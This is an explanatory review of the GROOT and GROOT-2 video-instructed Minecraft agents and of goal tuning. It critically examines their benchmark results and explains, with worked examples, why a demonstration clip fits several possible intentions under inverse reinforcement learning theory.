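The agent starts with the items it needs. For the snow golem task, these are in the agent's hotbar, the row of nine item slots at the bottom of the screen. All the clips came from a different biome.

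### 1,500 comparisons

The tests compared GROOT with STEVE-1 given clips, STEVE-1 given text, three versions of VPT and a group of three experienced human players. Each agent made ten 30-second videos of every task. A rater watched two contestants' videos of the same task and picked the better one, using a list of outcomes ranked from worst to best, so a contestant could win a comparison without completing the task. For the golem, the outcomes were placing nothing, placing one kind of block, placing both kinds and completing the golem.

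The researchers turned 1,500 of these choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Elo converts the ratings of two contestants, $R_A$ and $R_B$, into the probability that A wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

The human players came first and GROOT second, about 150 Elo points ahead of STEVE-1 prompted with clips. Since $10^{-150/400} = 0.42$, GROOT's chance of beating STEVE-1 is $1/1.42$, or about 70%.

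A gap like this builds up over many comparisons. After each one, the winner takes $8 \times (1-P)$ points from the loser, where $P$ was the winner's chance of winning. With a 150-point lead, GROOT gains 2.4 points if it beats STEVE-1 and loses 5.6 if it doesn't. If it wins 70% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out and the gap stays the same.

Cai and colleagues also calculated TrueSkill ratings, which come with an estimate of their own uncertainty:

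| | Rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 34.2 | 32.2–36.2 |
| GROOT | 29.1 | 27.3–30.9 |
| STEVE-1 with clips | 25.8 | 24.2–27.4 |
| STEVE-1 with text | 24.6 | 23.0–26.2 |
| VPT fine-tuned on early-game play | 22.2 | 20.6–23.8 |
| VPT, original | 20.7 | 19.1–22.3 |
| VPT trained to find diamonds | 19.2 | 17.4–21.0 |

GROOT's lead of 3.3 over STEVE-1 with clips is 2.7 times the uncertainty in the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though their ranges just touch. STEVE-1's two ratings are too close to show whether clips or text worked better for it. With TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that the human players would beat GROOT in about 80% of comparisons. On this scale, GROOT was still further from the humans than from STEVE-1, although the researchers describe it as "closing the human-machine gap".

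GROOT beat the other agents in every group of tasks except crafting, where STEVE-1 with clips did better. GROOT's biggest leads were in building and tool use. These group results are rough because they rest on few comparisons. Seven contestants make 21 pairs, so if the pairs were drawn equally often, each pair was compared about 71 times overall and about 12 times in each group.

The choice of tasks also affects the comparison with STEVE-1, because in several SkillForge tasks, such as digging three blocks and filling one, the final 0.8 seconds of a recording don't show the order of steps. STEVE-1 received one 16-frame clip per task, which the researchers picked from the same recordings as GROOT's. SkillForge is a fair test of what one clip can do, but a STEVE-1 user who splits a task into steps, as Lifshitz and colleagues did with the tower, might get better results.

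The main text lists 10 raters, but the appendix lists 15 and has each judging 100 pairs, which fits the total of 1,500 comparisons. The raters were students from the Minecraft project group, whose experience with the game ranged from a few hours to several years. They may have recognised GROOT's typical behaviour or wanted it to win, so outside raters would have given stronger evidence.

### Success rates on nine tasks

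Cai and colleagues counted how often GROOT completed each of nine tasks, which can't be worked out from a 70% chance of winning a comparison. They used fixed criteria for success. For example, the agent had to charge the bow fully before shooting, or place a bed and spend the night in it. For smelting, it only had to place a furnace and put the coal and the meat in the right slots.

GROOT came close to the human players' 100% success rate on six of the nine tasks: dyeing and shearing sheep, enchanting a sword, smelting food, shooting a bow, sleeping, and leading animals. It also did better than STEVE-1 at digging three blocks and filling one. But it built a snow golem in only 60% of attempts and made obsidian in 50%.

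The paper doesn't give the number of attempts behind these percentages. If they come from the ten videos per task, GROOT built six golems, and its true success rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%.

After watching the videos, the researchers concluded that GROOT couldn't reliably identify the items in its hotbar, such as water buckets, lava buckets, snow blocks and pumpkins, so it often failed to switch to the right one. STEVE-1 had the same problem. The researchers suggest that training did too little to make the network learn what is in the picture, and that also training it to answer questions about images might help.

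The explanation is plausible, since both tasks require switching between small, similar-looking icons. GROOT's image network also summarises each frame in a grid only seven cells wide, so the nine slots have to share cells. But the researchers didn't test the explanation, for instance by enlarging the icons or reordering the items. If they are right, some of the failures had little to do with the clip, because GROOT could have received the correct goal and still picked up the wrong bucket.

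Subtracting the travelling clip's scores helped on four of the nine tasks here, including obsidian and the golem. If the reported success rates include that correction, they would be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose how much to subtract using tasks on which they also measured GROOT's success.

### The diamond test

The researchers also tested whether clips could guide a longer task, mining diamonds, by giving GROOT two in a row. The first showed a player digging down from the surface, and the second showed one mining horizontally. The agent started on a plain with a diamond pickaxe and a night vision effect. A program switched to the second clip once the agent dug below layer 12, since diamonds are found almost entirely between layers 7 and 14. Each run lasted ten minutes.

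GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs (16%), and STEVE-1 found them in none of 25. The same person recorded the clips for both agents and tried several for STEVE-1.

These numbers establish very little about the difference between the two agents. Suppose both were equally good and four of the 50 runs were going to find diamonds in any case. The probability that all four would be GROOT's is

$$\frac{25\times24\times23\times22}{50\times49\times48\times47} = 0.055,$$

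or about one in 18. It doubles to 11% if a result of 0 to 4 in STEVE-1's favour would have counted as equally surprising. The 95% interval for GROOT's true success rate runs from about 5% to 36%, and STEVE-1's could be as high as 14%.

How the agents moved is better evidence. GROOT stayed at the same depth for a long time, while STEVE-1 soon went down to the bottom of the world and got stuck in bedrock, which players can't break. Staying level is part of how the player mines, but a clip of less than a second shows little of it.

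Even so, 16% isn't high for an agent that starts with the best tool for the job. Baker and colleagues' diamond agent started with nothing and did slightly better in the same ten minutes, but only after long practice with a hand-written reward. GROOT needed two short clips and a rule for switching between them.

### Joining two clips into one

The researchers also looked at how GROOT's encoder arranges clips in the goal space. They took 1,000 clips of each of seven activities, such as chopping trees, mining ores and trading with villagers. They found the clips by searching the contractors' event log for events that indicate each activity and keeping the 128 frames before each event. For example, picking up rotten flesh usually means that the player has just killed a zombie. They then used t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar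 lists close together.

Before training, the clips from all seven activities were mixed up on the map. Afterwards, they formed clusters, though some still overlapped, such as chopping trees and harvesting crops, which both consist largely of repeated attacks. This shows that training taught the encoder to tell these activities apart without labels, but it may be recognizing where the player is rather than what the player is doing, since ores are usually underground and trees are in forests.

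Next, the researchers shortened a clip of tree chopping and a clip of hunting and joined them. On the map, the embeddings of such joined clips lay between those of the two activities. The researchers ran GROOT ten times in a forest, measuring how much wood it collected, and ten times on a plain with animals, counting how many it killed. With the joined clip, GROOT did both activities, but only about 60% as much of each as with a clip of that activity alone.

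Cai and colleagues think this could be useful when a planning program suggests several goals and the agent has to pick the one that suits its surroundings. Picking a suitable goal is a narrower ability than carrying out two tasks in order. A forest is suited to chopping and a plain full of animals to hunting, so GROOT could do well in both places without keeping track of which task came first in the clip. Building a snow golem requires doing the steps in the right order, so a test with the two clips joined in the opposite order would have been more relevant to it.

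### Changing the goal space

To see what the KL term contributes, the researchers trained another version of GROOT without it. The version with the term collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood, while the two were about equally good at shooting a bow. Each result comes from ten attempts. The researchers suggest that the term matters when the agent has to find something, such as a tree or a patch of seagrass, in unfamiliar terrain, whereas shooting a bow works the same way everywhere.

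This result fits how the training works. Without the KL term, the encoder could shrink the noise in its goals to almost nothing, and the policy would train little on the goals in between, where a new user's clip may fall. The result also shows that the penalty had a noticeable effect, whichever of the two published formulas the team used. But the clusters on the t-SNE map were only slightly clearer with the term than without it, so the map's tidiness is a poor predictor of how well an agent will behave.

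The other change was to give the encoder three summary tokens instead of one:

| | One token | Three tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance run | 54.0 | 59.0 | +9% |
| Height of pillar | 37.6 | 13.3 | −65% |
| Grass collected | 23.8 | 5.6 | −76% |
| Seagrass collected | 3.3 | 0.9 | −73% |
| Dirt collected | 6.2 | 5.4 | −13% |
| Stone mined | 12.2 | 11.2 | −8% |

Three results fell sharply, and the changes in the other three were small enough that they could be noise.

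However, all six tasks consist of repeating one activity. Three tokens might help with a task that has stages, because the policy could attend to different tokens as it progresses. The experiment includes no task like the snow golem, so it doesn't test this.

In a preliminary experiment, the team replaced the video encoder with a text encoder and left the policy unchanged. They trained the text encoder on short labels from the event log, such as "mine block oak log". In 30 seconds, the agent collected 17.3 grass, 11.5 stone and 1.3 dirt, up from 3.9, 1.8 and none before this training. It got no better at collecting seagrass, for which there were only about 300 examples. The policy can therefore follow goals that don't come from a clip, although the researchers say text control is still weak.

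### One chosen clip per task

GROOT's results on each SkillForge task depend on a single clip, chosen from six recordings. The researchers write that GROOT is "quite sensitive to the selection of reference videos", but they don't report how it did with the other five.

As an invented example, suppose the six golem recordings had success rates of 90%, 60%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 20%. A published result of 60% would be correct for the second recording, but a user who made one recording without knowing how GROOT would respond could expect 45% on average and might get 20%. More attempts with the second recording would measure its success rate more precisely but wouldn't show how much the rate varies between recordings.

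According to the paper, the researchers chose clips by how relevant they looked, before seeing what the agent did with them. This introduces less bias than choosing the clip with the highest score, but it still favours GROOT if clips that look clear to a person also tend to work better. An ordinary user also may not have six clips to choose from. The SkillForge results therefore show that a well-chosen clip can steer GROOT in a new biome, but not how often a typical clip does.

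Cai and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to training without labels, which may have produced a goal space that doesn't match how people interpret a video. They suggest further training on human preferences. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) instead adjusts the goal, which makes finding the right clip less important.

### Later tests

Researchers have used GROOT as a baseline in several later projects, including a 100-task extension of SkillForge for GROOT-2. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) reused ten of the original tasks. GROOT did so well at sleeping and shooting a bow by the original criteria that the researchers had to devise stricter ones to measure any improvement.

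*Optimus-3* (2025), which presents a competing Minecraft agent, reports less favourable results for GROOT. On a scale from 0 to 1 for getting materials and items, GROOT scored 0.34 for wood, 0.17 for stone and 0.01 for diamond, while STEVE-1 scored 0.45, 0.22 and 0.05. The reported spreads for wood and stone overlap, so the reversed order of the two agents may not mean much. The table also doesn't show which clips GROOT received, and because GROOT is sensitive to the choice of clip, a poor choice could explain a low score.

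*MineStudio* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that would make an independent test easier. The package includes GROOT, STEVE-1 and VPT as ready-made models and an automatic benchmark, but the paper reports no scores for GROOT.

The most detailed later test uses that benchmark. The 2025 published version of *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares GROOT with STEVE-1 and two versions of VPT on 35 tasks, with 30 attempts at each of the 30 basic ones. The test isn't independent, because all the researchers belong to Team CraftJarvis. But it avoids one weakness of SkillForge by following a fixed rule for GROOT's clip, which is always the recording from the first set-up of a particular world.

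GPT-4o did the scoring. It looked at one frame from every second and a half of video and rated the agent's progress from 0 to 1, giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. Its ratings correlated with those of experienced players at 0.78, close to the 0.83 between two human raters. The averages below come from the scores for individual tasks, because several of the paper's printed averages don't match them:

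| Five tasks per group | GROOT, clip | STEVE-1, text | VPT, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Tool use | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Crafting | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mining | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Combat | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Building | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Combined tasks | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| All 35 tasks | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

(The VPT here is the version fine-tuned on early-game play.)

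GROOT again scored highest overall and did best, relative to the others, at building. But VPT scored 0.35 without any instruction. An agent can often tell what to do from its starting situation, and one that explores by habit will do well at exploring. A score of 0.49 therefore doesn't mean that the clip conveyed half of each task. The clip seems to matter most when the agent would otherwise be unlikely to do the task. On the snow golem task, for example, GROOT scored 0.65, STEVE-1 0.05 and VPT zero.

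The golem score is consistent with GROOT's 60% success rate in SkillForge, but its obsidian score was only 0.10. GROOT had made obsidian in half of its attempts in 2023, which should give a score of about 0.5 even with no partial credit. The new clip may have been worse, or the difference may come from the starting conditions, GPT-4o's judgement or a missing correction for travelling. STEVE-1 also led in crafting in both tests, though here it used text, and GPT-4o was least reliable on crafting videos.

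Zheng and colleagues then made six of the tasks harder by changing the surroundings, and ran each version ten times. GROOT's average progress fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The biggest drop was for sleeping in a bed, from 0.85 to 0.50. In the easy version, the bed stood in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard version, both were inside a house, and the agent sometimes opened a chest or walked out the door instead of using the bed. The researchers conclude that GROOT hadn't learned the skill robustly. Changing the biome, as SkillForge did, wouldn't have revealed this, because an empty plain and an empty desert both give the agent only one obvious thing to use.

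The researchers also tested STEVE-1 and VPT on a larger set of 150 tasks. They left out GROOT because someone would have had to play and record every task for it, which they decided would be too much work. STEVE-1 could take its instructions from the task descriptions.

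## Why one clip fits several intentions, and how GROOT-2 narrows them

GROOT did worse with a bed inside a house than with one on an empty plain, perhaps partly because the clip didn't make clear what the player wanted.

Suppose a clip shows a player tunnelling straight ahead until they reach a diamond and mine it. The person who supplies it could mean "get the diamond", "dig a straight tunnel" or "repeat these key presses". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each intention $g$ after a clip $c$:

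$$P(g\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(c\mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability of the intention before anyone sees the clip, and $P(c\mid g)$ is the probability that a player with that intention would produce the clip. This second probability is the same for all three intentions. If each intention has a probability of one third beforehand, the clip leaves those probabilities unchanged. A sharper or longer recording of the same tunnel wouldn't change them either.

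The same person then records a second clip, in which lava lies between the player and the diamond and the player digs around it. Someone who wants the diamond would very probably do this. Someone who wants a straight tunnel would rarely do it, and someone repeating the earlier key presses would have walked into the lava.

| Intention | Before the second clip | Likelihood of the detour | After the second clip |
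|---|---|---|---|
| Get the diamond | 33% | 0.9 | 94% |
| Dig a straight tunnel | 33% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Repeat these key presses | 33% | 0.01 | 1% |

The 94% depends on numbers that can't be read from either clip. If "get the diamond" had started at 10% and the other two intentions at 45% each, it would end at 77%. The likelihood of 0.05 also assumes a player who can dig straight when they want to. If a clumsy player would wander off course 60% of the time, "get the diamond" reaches only 60%. The detour also can't distinguish between intentions that both call for it, such as wanting this diamond and wanting any valuable ore.

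### Many rewards for one behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied this problem for more than two decades, with reward functions in place of intentions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given behaviour optimal. For a demonstrator who takes the same action $a_1$ in every state, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives their condition as

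$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

$R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward from each state onwards if the demonstrator carries on as before. The condition requires that no other action leads, on average, to states with a higher total.

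Take a tunnel with three positions: the start, the middle and the diamond. The player can move forward or stay put, always moves forward, and stops at the diamond because the tunnel ends there. With rewards $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the three positions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition reduces to

$$r_2 \ge r_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\,r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 \ge r_0.$$

Very different rewards pass:

| Start | Middle | Diamond | What the player would want |
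|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The diamond |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | To be anywhere beyond the start |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | To get away from the start |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

In this tunnel, an agent could adopt any of the first three and behave like the player. If the diamond were off to one side, only the reward for the diamond would give the agent a reason to turn.

Ng and Russell use rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. They prefer rewards that make the observed behaviour much better than the alternatives, and they penalise large rewards. In the tunnel, moving forward beats staying put by a total of $1.9r_2-0.9r_1-r_0$ over the three positions. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is 1.5 per unit of reward size, these rules select a reward of 1 for the diamond and 0 elsewhere. The calculation would give the same answer even if the player had been running from a monster at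 the start. The theorem establishes which rewards are possible for a demonstrator who behaves optimally, but not that the rules of thumb pick the right one.

An agent doesn't always need to identify the right intention. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's reward, without recovering that reward. But their agent works in the same environment as the expert, whereas someone who gives GROOT a clip wants the task done in a different one.

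Changing the environment also makes a second demonstration informative. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that demonstrators mix reward-seeking with randomness in a known way, so that how often they choose an action shows how much better it is than the alternatives. The lava clip is useful for a similar reason, although two short recordings show far less than the complete behaviour that the proof requires.

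### When the player might be making mistakes

Real players make mistakes, and nobody can tell from a clip which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

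They also construct three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. Applied to the tunnel clip, these are:

| Planner | Reward | Reading of the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts this way, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The player wanted nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the player took, 0 for the rest | The player wanted exactly these key presses |
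| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the player took, 0 for the rest | The player wanted to do anything else and failed at every step |

The usual way to choose among explanations that fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward. Any explanation that fits already contains the policy, and a few short operations turn the policy into any of the three absurd explanations, so all three are about as short as the shortest explanation. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds little to the program's length, so a sensible account of what a person wants is about as simple as its exact opposite. These results hold for programming languages that can express the operations briefly.

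They only conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to specify the size of every human bias, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so recorded behaviour alone can't settle these details.

More clips don't solve this version of the problem, because the proofs already assume an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that intentions are unknowable. People often agree about each other's aims, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and can't come from observation alone. In the lava case, the assumptions are that players can dig straight when they want to and don't swim in lava on purpose.

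Words can supply some of what a demonstration leaves out. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a person, a table and a laptop. A curved path might mean that the user wants the mug kept away from the laptop, wants it close to the person, or just likes curves. The instruction "stay away" is ambiguous too. The researchers gave a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked for a clearer instruction that would explain why the two paths differed. As in the lava example, the detour is evidence of what the user wants.

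A language model then marked which of 19 numbers describing the scene mattered for the clarified instruction, and training penalised the reward model if changes in the others affected its output. The method did up to 15% better than earlier ways of combining rewards with language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It only works if features such as the laptop's position are listed separately, and a Minecraft agent gets only pixels.

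### Mechanical imitation and posterior collapse

GROOT's encoder and policy together account for the behaviour in a recording, much as a reward and a planner do. The goal embedding can hold more or less information about what the player did, and the policy has to infer the rest from the frames. In *GROOT-2* (December 2024), Cai and colleagues argue that the training loss does not determine how much information the embedding holds. Many goal spaces fit the recordings about equally well, and most of them are of little use to someone who wants to specify a task with a clip.

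They arrange the possibilities by the ratio

$$R=\frac{\text{BC}}{\text{BC}+\text{KL}},$$

where BC is the behaviour-cloning part of GROOT's loss and KL is the penalty on information in the goal. (This $R$ is not a reward.) Mechanical imitation lies near $R = 0$, where the embedding contains nearly every action, and posterior collapse at $R = 1$, where it contains nothing. A useful embedding lies somewhere in between: it identifies the task and leaves the individual steps to the policy.

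One example is a clip of a player walking forward underground and mining a diamond. In a new world where lava lies in the way, an agent that has stored the route walks into the lava, while one that has stored the goal of mining the diamond goes around it.

The idea that models with equal losses can behave differently comes from earlier work on the same kind of model. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) found that models with similar values of the training bound reconstructed their inputs very differently. They recommended reporting the two parts of the bound separately instead of just the total.

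Even the two parts can't show whether an embedding has stored the right thing. Imagine a player in front of a tree who either chops it or walks past, and who either jumps first or doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, each choice carries 0.69 nats of information:

| The embedding stores | BC | KL | BC + KL | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Only whether the player chops | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.5 |
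| Only whether the player jumps | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1 |

All four rows have the same total, apart from rounding. Changing the weight of the KL term can favour storing both choices or neither, but no weight favours the chopping embedding over the jumping one, although a network might happen to learn one more easily. A person who supplies a clip of tree chopping wants the chopping embedding (second row) but could get the jumping one (third row). The information that only chopping matters has to come from outside the recordings.

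### Pulling clips towards their descriptions

GROOT-2 gets that information from descriptions attached to some of the recordings. For recordings without a description, the loss is nearly the same as GROOT's. Here $e$ is the encoder, which also supplies the prior, from the first frame alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dem}}=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim e(g\mid o_{1:T})}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},g)\right]+\beta_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(e(g\mid o_{1:T})\,\|\,e(g\mid o_1)\big).$$

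The weight $\beta_1$ takes the place of GROOT's $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$.

For a recording with a description $w$, the goal comes from the description instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lab}}=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim e(g\mid w)}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},g)\right]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim \mathrm{sg}[e(g\mid w)]}\big[\log e(g\mid o_{1:T})\big].$$

The sum trains the policy to produce the player's actions from the description alone. The last part, the alignment term, samples goals from the description's distribution and raises their probability under the clip's distribution. The stop-gradient operation, sg, prevents this term from changing the description's distribution, so the term only moves the clip's distribution towards the description's. Training adds the two losses, each averaged over its own set of recordings.

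The alignment term also discourages a clip's embedding from being too specific. Suppose the distributions are bell curves, as in GROOT, and for one number in the embedding the description "chop a tree" gives $N(1, 0.5^2)$. Before weighting, the term adds these amounts to the loss:

| Curve for the clip | Alignment loss |
|---|---|
| $N(0, 0.5^2)$ | 2.73 |
| $N(1, 0.5^2)$ | 0.73 |
| $N(1, 0.1^2)$ | 11.12 |

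The last curve is centred in the right place but is much narrower than the description's, and it receives the largest penalty. An encoder would need that kind of precision to record a player's exact path. The term also pulls two clips with the same description toward the same curve. Like paired demonstrations, this makes the encoder less likely to store the differences between the clips.

The description doesn't have to mention lava. If the goal specifies little more than "mine the diamond", the policy must choose its actions based on the current frames, and it learned to do that from players who generally avoid lava.

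### A hundred Minecraft tasks

Cai and colleagues trained GROOT-2 on 160 million frames of the OpenAI contractor recordings, about 35% of which had labels.

They then expanded SkillForge from 30 tasks to 100 and ran each task 30 times. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, and the last row weights each family by its number of tasks:

| Family (number of tasks) | VPT, no goal | STEVE-1, text | STEVE-1, clip | GROOT, clip | GROOT-2, text | GROOT-2, clip |
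|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat (16) | 11 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 40 | 37 |
| Hunt (10) | 20 | 9 | 10 | 28 | 43 | 48 |
| Ride (4) | 7 | 54 | 38 | 26 | 46 | 51 |
| Breed (8) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 20 |
| Craft (20) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| Mine (20) | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 37 | 36 |
| Interact (10) | 21 | 53 | 40 | 57 | 55 | 63 |
| Plant (12) | 22 | 33 | 43 | 75 | 75 | 77 |
| All 100 tasks | 11 | 17 | 18 | 30 | 40 | 43 |

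When given clips, GROOT-2 roughly doubled GROOT's success rate at combat and riding, and raised it from 28% to 48% at hunting. When hunting, GROOT tended to repeat the attack action, while GROOT-2 followed the animal. An attack clip fits "keep swinging" as well as "kill the animal", and a label that names the animal favours the second reading. The gains for interacting and planting were within the reported spread. GROOT already did well at both, so the clips for those tasks may have been clear enough. GROOT-2 still failed more than half of its attempts overall, including about 80% of its attempts at breeding animals.

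These gains can't all be attributed to the descriptions, because GROOT-2 also has different image and text networks. In a separate robot test, success rose from 76% to 82% when its image network started from weights trained on captioned pictures instead of random weights.

Cai and colleagues also trained versions with none, a quarter, half and all of the unlabelled Minecraft recordings. Performance on five tasks tested with clips improved as they added recordings. At climbing a mountain, the version trained on all the recordings scored five times as high as the version trained on none. No training description covered mountain climbing or opening chests, so the agent's ability at those tasks depended on unlabelled play. The experiment varied only the unlabelled recordings, so it doesn't show whether descriptions of other tasks helped the agent interpret a climbing clip.

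### Language Table

The evidence about descriptions is cleaner in Language Table, the robot simulation in which GROOT copied the arm's path. Cai and colleagues removed the descriptions from half of an existing dataset for one version of GROOT-2 and kept them all for another. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | GROOT, clip | GROOT-2, half labelled: clip | Half labelled: text | GROOT-2, all labelled: clip | All labelled: text |
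|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to another block | 8 | 78 | 84 | 82 | 86 |
| Push a block to a fixed place | 10 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| Push a block to one side of another | 4 | 64 | 74 | 62 | 76 |
| Push a block in a given direction | 8 | 78 | 82 | 80 | 84 |
| Separate two blocks | 12 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

On the four tasks that involve moving a block to a target, GROOT succeeded 4% to 10% of the time, and GROOT-2 succeeded 62% to 82% of the time. For each task, the researchers picked five reference clips with relatively clear intentions, so a random clip might do worse.

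Clips did slightly worse than text overall, and Cai and colleagues suspect that the clips were still ambiguous. When a clip shows an arm pushing a red block against the left side of a blue one, the person who gave the clip might want the blocks together or the red one on the left. The results fit this explanation, since clips fell furthest behind text, by 10 to 14 points, on the task where the side matters.

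Removing the labelled loss cut GROOT-2's success with clips from 76% to 10%. (The paper's text describes this version as failing every task, but its table gives 10%.) The arm went back to copying the path in the clip. Since the original GROOT scored 8%, the newer network contributed very little here without the descriptions. However, the researchers removed the whole labelled loss, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the alignment term.

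They also removed the loss for unlabelled recordings, and success with text fell from 82% to 12%. By their account, both failures then appeared in the same model: the encoder stored the action sequence because nothing limited the information in a clip's embedding, and the sentence embeddings collapsed and stopped influencing the policy.

In another experiment they kept the number of recordings fixed and changed the share with descriptions. Success with text rose from 10% with no descriptions to 65% with a quarter of the recordings labelled and 82% with half, then barely changed, reaching 83% at 80%. The paper suggests half as a good balance between cost and performance. We can learn little about clips from these results, because an agent that has never trained on sentences will fail to follow them. In the other results, success with clips was 10% without the labelled loss, 76% with half the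 recordings labelled and 78% with all of them. The smallest useful share could be well below half, but it can't be determined from these figures.

Labels can be scores as well as sentences. In four Atari games, the team labelled 30% of the recordings with the player's final score, then gave the agent clips of good, average and poor play. A clip of poor play could mean "play this game" or "play this badly", and score labels teach the agent the second reading. Without labels, the agent could roughly tell high scores from low ones in three of the games. Adding the labels made it match the standard of play in the clips more closely, especially in *Hero* and *Name This Game*. What counts as the intention therefore depends on who writes the labels and what they record.

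### The need for recorded actions

Both of GROOT-2's losses require the player's actions, and Cai and colleagues name this requirement as the method's main limitation. An inverse dynamics model like VPT's could infer the missing actions in Minecraft web videos, but training that model also requires recorded actions.

Another approach, latent action learning, is meant to infer actions from video alone. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and a second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. If the player causes most of the changes, the code should represent the player's actions. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested this in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), using simulated walking and running bodies with added moving backgrounds, camera shake and changes of colour. The codes then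 also represented the background, because it helped predict the later frame. Minecraft has similar distractions, such as wandering animals and flowing water.

Nikulin and colleagues also supplied the true actions for about 2.5% of the data while the codes were still forming. This multiplied performance by 4.2 on average, bringing it to 44% of what behaviour cloning achieved with every action recorded. Using the same labels only afterwards, to translate finished codes into actions, worked much less well because the codes had already mixed the body's movements with the scenery.

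## Changing the prompt: tuned goals, better-cut clips and marked objects

For GROOT-2, Cai and colleagues trained a new agent whose encoder turns clips into better goals. Keeping the original GROOT agent and correcting its goal takes less compute. GROOT's goal is a list of 512 numbers, and the policy accepts any such list, even one that didn't come from a video.

### Adjusting the goal by trial and error

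*Preference Goal Tuning*, first released in December 2024 as *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference*, starts from a prompt's embedding and improves it without changing the policy:

1. Encode a clip in the usual way to get a starting goal.
2. Have the agent attempt the task many times with that goal.
3. Keep the 180 best and the 180 worst attempts.
4. Adjust the goal so that the policy becomes more likely to take the actions in the good attempts and less likely to take those in the bad ones.
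5. Go back to step 2 with the new goal. Results kept improving for up to three rounds.

For a good attempt $w$ and a bad attempt $l$, step 4 minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(w)-\ell(l)]\big),\qquad \ell(\tau)=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},g)}{\pi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},g_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the goal at the start of the round, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ is 0.6. The quantity $\ell$ measures how much more likely the actions in an attempt are under the new goal than under $g_{\text{ref}}$. The formula comes from Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

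At the start of a round the two goals are the same, so both values of $\ell$ are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Suppose a change to the goal makes the actions in the good attempt three times as likely overall and those in the bad attempt half as likely. The two values of $\ell$ then differ by $\ln 3+\ln 2=1.79$, and the loss falls to 0.29.

The bad attempts were essential. When the researchers adjusted the goal by cloning only the good attempts, GROOT's success at mining obsidian fell from 42% to 18%. When they used both good and bad attempts, it rose to 57%. The good attempts probably contain many of the same mistakes as the bad ones, and cloning reinforces those too.

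These are the results for four of the 17 tasks. For the last two columns, the researchers changed things such as the world, the biome, the tools or the position of objects after tuning:

| | Clip | Tuned goal | Clip, new conditions | Tuned goal, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (average reward) | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Make a crafting table | 5.4% | 14.6% | 6.0% | 18.4% |
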